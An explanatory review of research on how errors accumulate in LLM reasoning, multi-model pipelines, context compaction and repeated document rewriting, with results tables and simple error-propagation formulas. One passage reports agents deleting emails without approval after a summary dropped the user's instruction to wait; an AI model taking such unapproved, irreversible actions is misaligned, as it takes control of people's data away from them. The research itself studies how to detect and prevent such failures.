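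Once a model solves its training problems nearly every time, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice in recovering from mistakes. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, provided that practice by starting a model partway through failed attempts. They took 2,147 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, and collected one failed attempt at each. They cut each one off at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there to the right answer. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after training on the same problems without the failed beginnings.

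To measure recovery, the researchers gave each model between 10% and 90% of a wrong solution from an earlier run and let it finish. They used 131 questions that every model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Every model's accuracy fell as the supplied part got longer, but it fell more slowly after training on failed beginnings. The table shows accuracy when 30% of a wrong solution was supplied.

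| Training | Nothing supplied | 30% of a wrong solution | 30% of a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

A wrong beginning lowered the original model's score by 12 points, and a right one raised it by 20. Training on failed beginnings reduced the loss to 6.5 points and the gain to about 12, so it increased robustness but reduced consistency, as a more cautious strategy does in the ski-rental problem. By these figures, the model trained on failed beginnings does better than the original when more than about 36% of the supplied beginnings are wrong. The original would still gain from using supplied beginnings until about 62% of them were wrong. Training on new problems raised the model's general ability by about as much as training on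 failed beginnings did, but made it slightly more vulnerable to wrong beginnings, which suggests that recovering from them is a separate skill.

Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only in mathematics. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) found large gains on other tasks, all of which have exact checkers. A program checked every step, and the model learned to return to the last point from which it could still succeed. In one task, the model had to find a route through a network while seeing only the exits from its current position, so a wrong turn might not become apparent until several moves later. Training on failed routes as well as successful ones raised the success rate by 72.7 points. The gain was 17 or 18 points on small sudoku puzzles and 13 on a block-stacking task.

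### Errors that a second attempt escapes

A model that goes wrong can resample, which means discarding its latest steps and trying again from an earlier point. This works only when the model can reach the right answer from that point. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters can do so on problems from mathematics competitions. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step of the solutions, and people verified its judgements. More than 85% of the points where a solution went wrong came in the first 30% of that solution. The model usually then continued at length with steps that made sense locally but built on the error.

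The researchers went back to the last valid step of each failed solution and had the model continue from there several times. In a little over 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the original failure came from an unlucky step. The rest stayed wrong even with the faulty step removed. More attempts might have rescued some of them, but in many the model probably didn't know how to solve the problem, and discarding doubtful text can't fix that. A recipient that can't verify the text would also struggle to know how much to discard, because it has no equivalent of the judge that located the last valid step.

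An answer's stability is a poor substitute for such a judge. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked models for their current answer while they were reasoning. A short continuation corrected a wrong answer 10.3% of the time for a Qwen3 model and 5.4% for a DeepSeek model when that answer had stayed the same over the last few requests. The rates were 31.3% and 27.9% when fewer than half of the recent answers agreed with it. A recipient that accepts an answer because it has stayed the same will therefore tend to accept the errors that further reasoning is least likely to correct.

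The third standard, smoothness, requires that a slightly wrong text do only limited harm. The gradual decline Kim and colleagues found seems to meet this standard, but averages can hide sudden drops. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers cut failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the solutions they show, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. If the fall comes at a different place in each solution, the average over many solutions will look smooth. A few more lines of a single supplied text could then turn probable success into probable failure.

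Late 2026 results for agents are worse still. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents partway through tool-using tasks, after something has gone wrong, and distinguishes correcting the error from recovering completely. Across all models tested, agents recovered completely in only 2% of runs without help. With a repair plan, they corrected the error in 11% of runs but recovered completely in only 5%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

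## How a model's own earlier errors affect its next steps

In a long task, a model soon conditions mostly on its own output. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next step, and a wrong one stays there unless the model or its software removes it. The simplest estimate of how long a model can keep going assumes that errors have no effect on later steps.

### Success at a constant error rate

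Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s, called its horizon, is therefore

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how much small improvements matter. They then tested its assumption that accuracy is the same at every step and found that the assumption was false.

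### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the main experiment, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

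Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This turn accuracy also fell as the task went on.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The input was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy has dropped since the first turn despite an error-free history, the cause must be length. If accuracy is even lower after an equally long history with more errors, the errors must be responsible for the further drop. The researchers found both effects and call the second one self-conditioning.

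Larger models stayed much more accurate over many turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. This mechanism differs from self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as knowledge.

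In thinking mode, where they reason before each answer, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Reasoning also helped models do many additions in a single turn. Even the largest models tested failed beyond about six numbers without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time. By the same measure, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps. All these scores date from 2025.

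### Three attempted remedies

Telling models to check their own work had limited benefit in one test. The prompt told them to recheck their previous total in every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This raised the accuracy of Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and they then failed more abruptly. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they often made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

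Majority voting helped only slightly. In each turn, the researchers sampled many answers from Gemma3 12B, using about as much text in total as one answer with written reasoning, and kept the most common answer. The model still did much worse than it did with reasoning. One probable reason is that all the samples came from the same input, so if errors in the history made a particular wrong answer more likely, they did so in every sample.

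Gemma3 12B lasted longer when the software kept only the most recent turns in context, and the improvement grew as the window shrank. However, this task suits a short window unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. A short window also removes the earlier words, which the model needs to discover that the last total was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake or built on it. They estimate that this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know how to do the task.

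### What breaks, and what merely persists

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) uses a ledger of 400 records to separate the parts of a task, because a falling success rate doesn't show which part is failing. For each record, the model has to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it has to report a duplicate instead. The main tests ran Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, 20 times on each of two machines, and kept the model's own answers in its history.

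The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% of steps on the first machine, although Serval can't rule out an increase. Duplicate recognition got worse. Among runs that had not yet made a duplicate-recognition error, the rate of these errors rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Much of that increase came from harder questions late in the run. The longest gaps between a code and its repeat, 150 and 300 records, can occur only late, and the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats in the second half. For gaps of 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The model also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more stored codes to confuse.

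Serval then checked whether earlier errors were needed for this decline by counting only steps with no error of any kind before them. The duplicate error rate still rose, from 0.1% to 1.3%. The increase rests on only five late errors, and Serval chose the check after seeing the data. Still, it suggests that a rising error rate isn't enough to show self-conditioning. The controlled histories in the running-sum experiment are much better evidence of it, because they change the errors while keeping the length and the task the same.

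Added text easily broke the counter. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, while copying and adding were affected far less, if at all. A helpful block that listed the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but also broke the counter in every run, in half of them by about the eighteenth record. Text supplied to help with one part of a task can therefore damage another part that was working perfectly.

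In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, it was still 10 too high up to twenty steps later, because the model kept correctly adding one to the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy measure would count all these later steps as correct. A wrong value in the history can thus keep later values wrong without making the model more likely to make new mistakes, and a remedy for self-conditioning wouldn't correct the inherited error.

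When each later record came with a note from outside the model giving the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. Similar notes prevented every counter error in 20 runs with the irrelevant text, whereas 19 runs had errors when neutral text of the same length replaced the notes. A single note after the first error was much less reliable. Only 4 of the 15 runs that needed one then kept the counter correct to the end.

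Software can easily supply such a note for a counter, because it can count the records it has sent. But for most of what an agent carries forward, such as its reason for ruling out an option, no outside source has an exact record. Serval's results also come from one family of non-thinking models on one artificial task. This counter stayed accurate, but the running total, which needs a lookup and a two-digit addition each time, did not.

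### If every error makes the next one likelier

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, describe how fast errors might build up. Let q be the error rate at a step when every earlier step was correct, and suppose each earlier error adds c to the error rate of every later step. The average error rate at step t is then about

q(1 + c)^(t−1).

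With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the error rate rises from 1% at the first step to 10.9% at the fiftieth. Multiplying the 50 success rates together, as in the constant-accuracy model, gives an overall success rate of about 12%, compared with about 60% if the error rate stays at 1%. Liu and colleagues didn't fit q or c to any data, so these values only illustrate the formula. They also point out that real errors may not add up this simply.

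The chance of a run with no errors is still 60%, not 12%. The 12% figure comes from multiplying success rates across steps as if the steps were independent, but here the extra errors occur only in runs that already contain one. The other 40% of runs average 5.3 errors each instead of 1.3.

Self-conditioning can affect a model only after its first error, so it doesn't change the success rate on a task that a single error ruins. Nor can it explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early in the running sum. It matters when a task can tolerate a few errors, or when the model might still repair them.

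### Retrying a step without keeping the failures

Checking each result before it enters the history can stop errors from building up. Liu and colleagues analyse a simple version in which, at each step, the model generates candidates one at a time until a checker accepts one. The system keeps that candidate and discards the rejected ones. If the checker rejects R candidates in a row, the system abandons the task.

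Suppose that, whenever the history is correct, the checker rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the candidates it accepts are wrong. The chance of completing N steps with every result correct is then at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, half of all candidates are rejected, and one in 5,000 accepted candidates is wrong. The system is guaranteed a 95.6% chance of completing every step correctly. On average, it needs fewer than 200 of the 1,200 attempts allowed.

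More retries make the system less likely to give up, but they don't make an accepted result more likely to be correct. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the guaranteed chance of completing 100 steps without accepting a wrong result can't exceed 37%, however many retries are allowed. Raising that guarantee to 95% requires that no more than one accepted result in about 1,950 be wrong, which is hard even for a good checker. Suppose the model gets 90% of steps right, and the checker passes every correct result and catches 99% of the wrong ones. About one accepted result in 900 is then wrong, and the guarantee is only 89%. A stricter checker could reach 95%, but it might cost more to run or reject more correct results. These are worst-case figures, and a system that can repair accepted errors later may do better.

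The guarantee also depends on keeping rejected attempts out of the model's input. An agent that tries again with its failures still in its input breaks this assumption, and its results can get worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B solve problems and then repeatedly revise its own previous answer. Its accuracy gradually fell. When they instead took the most common answer from the model's independent attempts, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

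Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the guarantee. In one experiment, four models solved the second of two mathematics problems 57.2% of the time when their input included the answer to the first, and 36.2% of the time when it didn't. The second problem didn't depend on the first, and the two prompts gave different instructions, so the gain can't be attributed to reusing the first answer.

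### Do reasoning models escape the effect?

The thinking models that ignored their earlier mistakes in the running sum could work out the total again because the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in their input. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning may therefore protect a model only on tasks where it can recompute earlier results.

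Even that may be too optimistic. Cheng and colleagues gave reasoning models complete problems, each with a wrong draft solution, and told them to verify the draft before solving the problem. They chose problems that the stronger open-weight models solved only some of the time. Most models did worse with the draft in their input than without it, even though they could have ignored it. The table shows average accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems.

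| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 75.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 36.0% |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that resisted errors in the running sum, but it lost more than 14 points here. A draft, unlike a list of earlier totals, contains reasoning the model can adopt. The problems are also much harder, so starting again takes more effort and is less certain to succeed. The strongest models lost only a few points, and there were so few problems that Gemini 3 Pro's drop could be due to chance.

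Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy still dropped on most tasks even when they told the models in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. In a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the new solutions remained closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft. In runs where the model had itself identified the draft as wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

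The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it had originally scored without a draft. On the 2025 problems, it gained only 2 points. The trained model also did notably worse than before when the draft was correct, because it had become less able to use it.

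Models become less accurate when a conversation contains a wrong answer presented as their own, and repeating that answer makes the effect larger. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. On problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. On multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after the same answer had appeared five times. The inserted answers were random wrong options, so the models weren't just repeating errors they would have made anyway. Training with inserted errors helped models resist them, but it didn't reliably help a model correct its own mistakes over several attempts.

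Reasoning training makes models check themselves more. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), self-correction appears in 21% to 55% of responses from thinking models and 3% to 15% of responses from comparable models without that training. But the checks often fail. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It openly corrected the error 26.9% of the time and reached the right answer without mentioning the error 45.3% of the time. In the remaining 27.8% of cases, the error led to a wrong answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that 89% of the wrong solutions it examined from four reasoning models contained an early wrong commitment that later checking failed to undo.

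A long history may also make a model less likely to check its work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that additional text in the input shortened models' reasoning and made them check their work less often. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of finished reasoning improved the answers, and this worked better when the researchers also removed the additional text.

In agent tasks, recomputing an answer may not be enough, because an earlier mistake can already have changed the situation. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong move, while agents that compared consequences several moves ahead often did. The low recovery rates in *SecondChance* suggest that recovery remains hard for agents as of late 2026.

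Compaction can remove the information a model needs to recompute an earlier result. If a summary kept only the running total and dropped the earlier words, a thinking model that inherited a wrong total couldn't recalculate it. The running-sum experiment with thinking models didn't test this case, because every word stayed in the input.

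## How errors pass along a chain of models

When several models work in sequence, each one reads the output of the model before it and often nothing else. The same happens when one agent repeatedly summarizes its history, since each summary replaces the text it came from. An error near the start of such a chain reaches the end unless a later stage corrects it, so the final error rate depends on how often stages make errors and how often they correct them.

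### Errors made and errors corrected

Suppose each stage turns a correct input into a wrong output with probability e, and corrects a wrong input with probability r, the recovery rate. If a share x of chains currently hold a wrong output, the share after the next stage is

x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e.

This share stops changing when the errors corrected, xr, equal the new errors, (1 − x)e. That happens at x = e/(e + r). With e = 0.05, the long-run error share is 20% if r = 0.20 and 71% if r = 0.02. A chain that starts from correct material approaches this level gradually. After d stages its error share is

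[e/(e + r)] · [1 − (1 − e − r)^d],

and without any recovery this becomes 1 − (1 − e)^d. The table shows the results for e = 0.05.

| Stages | r = 0.20 | r = 0.02 | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.7% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 69.5% | 92.3% |

Recovery makes only a modest difference in a four-stage pipeline, but it largely determines the outcome of a long chain. In the long run, only the ratio of the error rate e to the recovery rate r matters, so cutting e from 0.05 to 0.005 has the same effect as raising r from 0.02 to 0.20. This error model treats each output as either right or wrong, which leaves out self-conditioning, where an output that is already wrong makes further errors more likely.

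It also assumes that errors are independent from stage to stage, but real errors tend to cluster, which can reduce the share of chains that end up wrong. Suppose every stage errs half the time on the hardest tenth of tasks and never on the rest. The average error rate at the first stage is still 5%, but at most 10% of chains are wrong, even after many stages without recovery.

But clustering can also undermine recovery. Suppose half of all new errors are obvious and each later stage corrects them with probability 0.4, but no stage corrects the other half. The next stage then corrects a new error with an average probability of 0.2, as in the first column of the table. After 50 stages, 72% of chains contain an error that no stage will ever correct, compared with the 20% in the table. An average recovery rate measured over a few stages is a poor guide to errors in a long chain, because the errors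 that remain are the ones that later stages are least likely to correct.

### A wrong figure becomes a story

Singh and Pawar built a chain of four models to answer questions about company accounts. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the result for consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 errors across 140 questions, always right after the first stage. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

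They then checked every stage for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o judged which claims looked suspicious, without reference material, and a simple program compared the numbers with known correct values.

| Text checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
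| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The inflated cost figure from the first section, 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion, shows why errors get harder to find. Anyone with the filing can spot the error in the Researcher's output by comparing the two numbers. The Analyst then reports that costs rose by 8.3%. To check this, a reader also needs the previous year's figure and has to redo the calculation. If that earlier figure was right, costs fell by about 4%. The Writer describes the supposed rise as "significant cost headwinds" caused by supply problems. If a later summary kept only that phrase, a program that compares numbers would have nothing to compare. The Reviewer can confirm that the 8.3% rise and the headwinds are consistent with the 71.2 billion figure, because both are based on that wrong number.

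A judge without the filings can only assess whether a figure is plausible. In a separate test on the Researcher's figures, four other models found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. The dollar amounts were probably harder to catch because a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher than they are.

Some of the decline in the table may have a more benign cause. A Writer limited to 500 words leaves out many figures, and a wrong figure that is left out no longer needs detecting. In a second experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Flash played all the roles, 60.7% of the inserted errors remained in the final report without any checking.

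### What the escape rates measure

That second experiment compared no checks, one check at the end, after the Reviewer, and a check at every handoff. The checks used the same kind of program, which matched numbers against reference values. Errors survived into the final report 60.7% of the time without checks, 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. The share of reports free of inserted errors rose from 18.6% with no checks to 68.6% with checks at every handoff.

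In this arrangement, no later model could act on an error that the final check flagged, so that check could not reduce the number of errors that survived. Its small gain of 2.3 points is presumably chance variation between runs and doesn't show that late checks find nothing. In the first experiment the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final version, so a late check that could send the report back for correction might have removed many of them.

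Singh and Pawar also report that the probability of an error escaping rises from 24.6% at the first handoff to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Each figure is 100% minus the share of errors that the check at that handoff flagged, in the runs with all three checks. Each share seems to be calculated from all 346 errors, because the stated margins of error fit that number. But only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by the third check, which flagged 10.7% of the original errors, or roughly 43% of those that remained. The first check flagged about 78% of the errors still present and the second about 74%, so the escape rate among those errors rises from about 22% to 26% and then 57%. Turning calculations into prose does seem to make errors harder to catch, but the effect is much smaller than in the published figures.

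### Errors that pass from one tool call to the next

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage inherited errors do. A model had to call a series of tools, each of which took a number and returned another. Whether the returned number was odd or even determined which tool came next, so one wrong choice changed everything that followed.

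The researchers scored each call twice. For the first score, p, they gave the model a correct history up to that point. For the second, g, the model continued from its own earlier calls. They define propagation loss as

L = 1 − g/p,

the share of a model's ability that it loses to its own earlier mistakes. In tasks with six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of calls right with a correct history and 17.9% with its own, a loss of 0.69. ALLaM 2 7B, another small model, had a loss of 0.68. For the Llama model, the loss was 0.15 with two calls and 0.39 with four.

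Tests that use a single task length understate this loss, because an error in the final call cannot affect later calls. Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors in tasks with four calls, but six of them came at the final call, so it seemed to have almost no propagation loss. With six calls, its loss was 0.19. Two models that look equally accurate can therefore differ in propagation loss simply because one tends to err later than the other.

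Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls, and GPT-OSS-120B made one original error. Their low losses show that the tasks were easy for them, but not how either model would handle a wrong value from another source.

Noorain and colleagues show that their scoring makes it impossible to estimate the recovery rate r from data like these. Each tool computes its result with constants that the model never sees. After a wrong call, the model holds a wrong number and can't work out the right one, so it can't return to the expected answers except by luck. The models recovered in none of the 580 opportunities, and any model would have had the same result. When the researchers instead gave credit for the right next call given the number the model held, the two small models did only about 15% and 32% worse after an error than before one. Most of the loss therefore came from correct work on a wrong number,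 as with the miscounted ledger in Serval's experiment.

The same pattern appears in longer, more realistic tasks. Xu and colleagues tested models on 68 data analyses averaging 33 requests each, and accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of all failures were cascade errors (sound steps that inherit a wrong result), failures to recall earlier information, or uses of the wrong version of a result. Cascade errors were the most common of the three, so they probably made up at least a sixth of all failures. A coding agent assigned the causes, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human auditors.

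### What summaries drop between sessions

Summaries handed from one session to the next lose instructions as well as facts. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its history was compacted. Afterwards, when told to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. One of those 28 summaries also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

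The researchers then placed 15 such constraints in long conversations, and summaries kept them 17% of the time on average. The better summarisers kept roughly 90% of constraints when summarising about 10,000 tokens of agent history, but this share fell steadily as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. Constraints on how to reach an answer disappeared most often. Stating a constraint more forcefully, repeating it or placing it near the end usually helped, but did not make any summariser reliable.

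Many of these conversations were artificial, because the researchers joined separate exchanges on similar topics to reach the required length, so a summariser might reasonably assume that an instruction from the first of a hundred exchanges had expired. But no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the constraints even when they came from real software issues, with the agent's original work on them.

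*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much better retention in real coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 sessions, or about 75% according to a different automatic judge. However, instructions about how to work and what not to do were dropped about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets what it was building can recover that from the files it has already written, but those files don't show that the user told it to ask before deleting anything.

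The same study followed three rules through 30 successive compactions. On average, the summaries had lost 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. If each compaction had lost the same share as the first, 2.92 would have been lost by the tenth. Rules in the first summary evidently lasted longer, probably because each later summariser updated an existing summary and could copy them. But a lost rule could not be recovered, so the chain has r = 0 and the losses keep adding up. A check straight after the first compaction would have caught more new losses than a check after any other single compaction.

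### What repeated rewriting alters

Rewriting can also damage a document that is meant to stay intact. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Each edit ran in a new session where the model saw only the current documents, so it could not compare them with the original.

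After 20 edits, the best of 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had preserved 80.9% of the content by the benchmark's measures. Claude 4.6 Opus preserved 73.1%, GPT 5.4 preserved 71.5%, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly, but few did as well in any other field. Models also preserved less of long documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% in those of 10,000.

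Average scores fell gradually, but about 80% of the total loss came from sudden failures that each removed at least a tenth of a document's score in one pair of edits. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs, and the documents in its other runs stayed in fairly good condition. Someone who inspects the first few edits may therefore find nothing wrong and trust the next one even though it ruins the document.

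Uneven risk may also explain why the damage slowed down. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in the first pair of edits. A constant loss at that rate would have left 56% after ten pairs, but 71.5% remained. Losses continued up to 100 edits, by which point 58.7% was left.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best models mostly altered it. This makes the best models' errors harder to find in one respect. A recipient can notice that a ledger has 90 entries instead of 100, but counting the entries won't reveal a plausible wrong amount in one of them.

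Rewriting prose has similar effects. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortions accumulated when models translated a text back and forth between languages, although less random sampling and tighter instructions reduced them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an experiment in which agents passed a message along a line, and found that the message drifted from the original significantly faster without the instruction to transmit it "as accurately as possible".

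A model that rewrites a text may also change how certain it sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that this happens even with less random sampling, which had reduced other distortions in earlier studies. Over repeated rewriting, the change sometimes levelled off and sometimes kept growing in the same direction, so a cautious guess can become a firm statement even if no model adds a new claim.

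### Keeping sources and marking doubt

Keeping important text out of the rewriting can prevent these losses. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach the list to each summary. The list held over 90% of the constraints. Compliance with them, measured on two-option questions where chance is 50%, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method works because the user's messages are easy to identify and make up only a small part of a long history, which also kept the added time to at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. A fact buried in thousands of lines of tool output is harder to select in advance.

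Supplying the right text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Even with the instruction restated after compaction, 13 sessions had unapproved deletions, down from 30. In the pipeline for company accounts, the checks attached corrections to the errors they found, but in a third of these cases the next model left the number blank instead of using the correction. For an irreversible action such as deletion, it's safer if the software itself blocks the action until it is approved.

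Passing on figures as labelled data could also keep them checkable. A field for total costs, with the amount and the page of the filing it came from, would let the Reviewer look up the number however the Writer had used it. Singh and Pawar didn't test this, but *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compared models that wrote queries for a code-analysis tool with models that filled in a fixed form, which ordinary software turned into queries. The form raised correct results by 15 points for one large model and 25 for another. Smaller models gained only 3 to 5 points because they often filled in the form incorrectly. The recipient in this experiment was also a program, not another model.

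A fixed field would also preserve warnings such as "unconfirmed", since software can copy them from one stage to the next without rewording them. A stated probability, however, has to be updated at each stage. Suppose the first model gives each figure a 95% chance of being correct, and 95% of them are. If each of four later stages corrupts 5% of the correct figures and never repairs a wrong one, only 77% are correct at the end, so a label of 95% would be misleading.

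### Starting again and checking early

A stage that ignores the inherited output and works from the original sources makes only its own errors. In the two-state model, its recovery rate is 1 − e, or 95% here, so the error share returns to 5% whatever it was before. Passing work along would be pointless if every stage did this, but doing it at every fifth stage keeps the error share at or below 23% however long the chain, even with no recovery in between.

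Xu and colleagues cleared all of an agent's stored variables and intermediate results once during a task, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed from the written history. Clearing helped slightly on tasks where the agent got up to 70% of the later answers right without it, and hurt considerably on tasks where the agent got more right. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores without clearing, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average in any second run. But it makes sense that starting again does the most harm when the inherited work was good. A model that can't check the quality of that work therefore can't determine whether starting again would help or hurt.

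Checking takes less work than starting again, and Singh and Pawar recommend checking before each step that changes the form of the information. They would put the first check right after the figures are extracted, and others wherever parallel pieces of work merge or a result enters long-term memory. *Slipstream* applies a similar idea to compaction by validating a summary against the agent's history. This check should happen before the summary replaces that history in the agent's input.

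The pipeline experiment overstates the case for putting a single check first, because every inserted error was present before the first check. In practice, the Analyst and the Writer make mistakes too. Suppose each of the first three stages introduces an error 5% of the time, nothing repairs it, and checks at the three handoffs would catch 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors present. A single check would then catch an error in 3.9% of chains at the first handoff, 7.2% at the second and 6.1% at the third. The second handoff would be the best place for the check because more errors have accumulated by then and most are still easy to check.

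### Several checkers, one blind spot

Redundancy, which means doing the same work or check more than once, helps much less when the models' errors have a shared cause. Suppose three models each summarise a history, and each gets a given fact wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong at most about 0.7% of the time. But if four of those five percentage points come from something all three share, such as an invented detail in the history they read, the vote is wrong about 4% of the time, and adding more models hardly helps.

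Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use redundant checkers to filter a model's answers. One model proposes an answer, n copies of a checker each vote on it, and the system accepts it if at least k approve. Otherwise the model tries again. Let b be the share of proposed answers that are bad, and let P_b and P_g be the chances that a bad and a good answer collect enough votes. The share of accepted answers that are bad is then

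bP_b / (bP_b + (1 − b)P_g).

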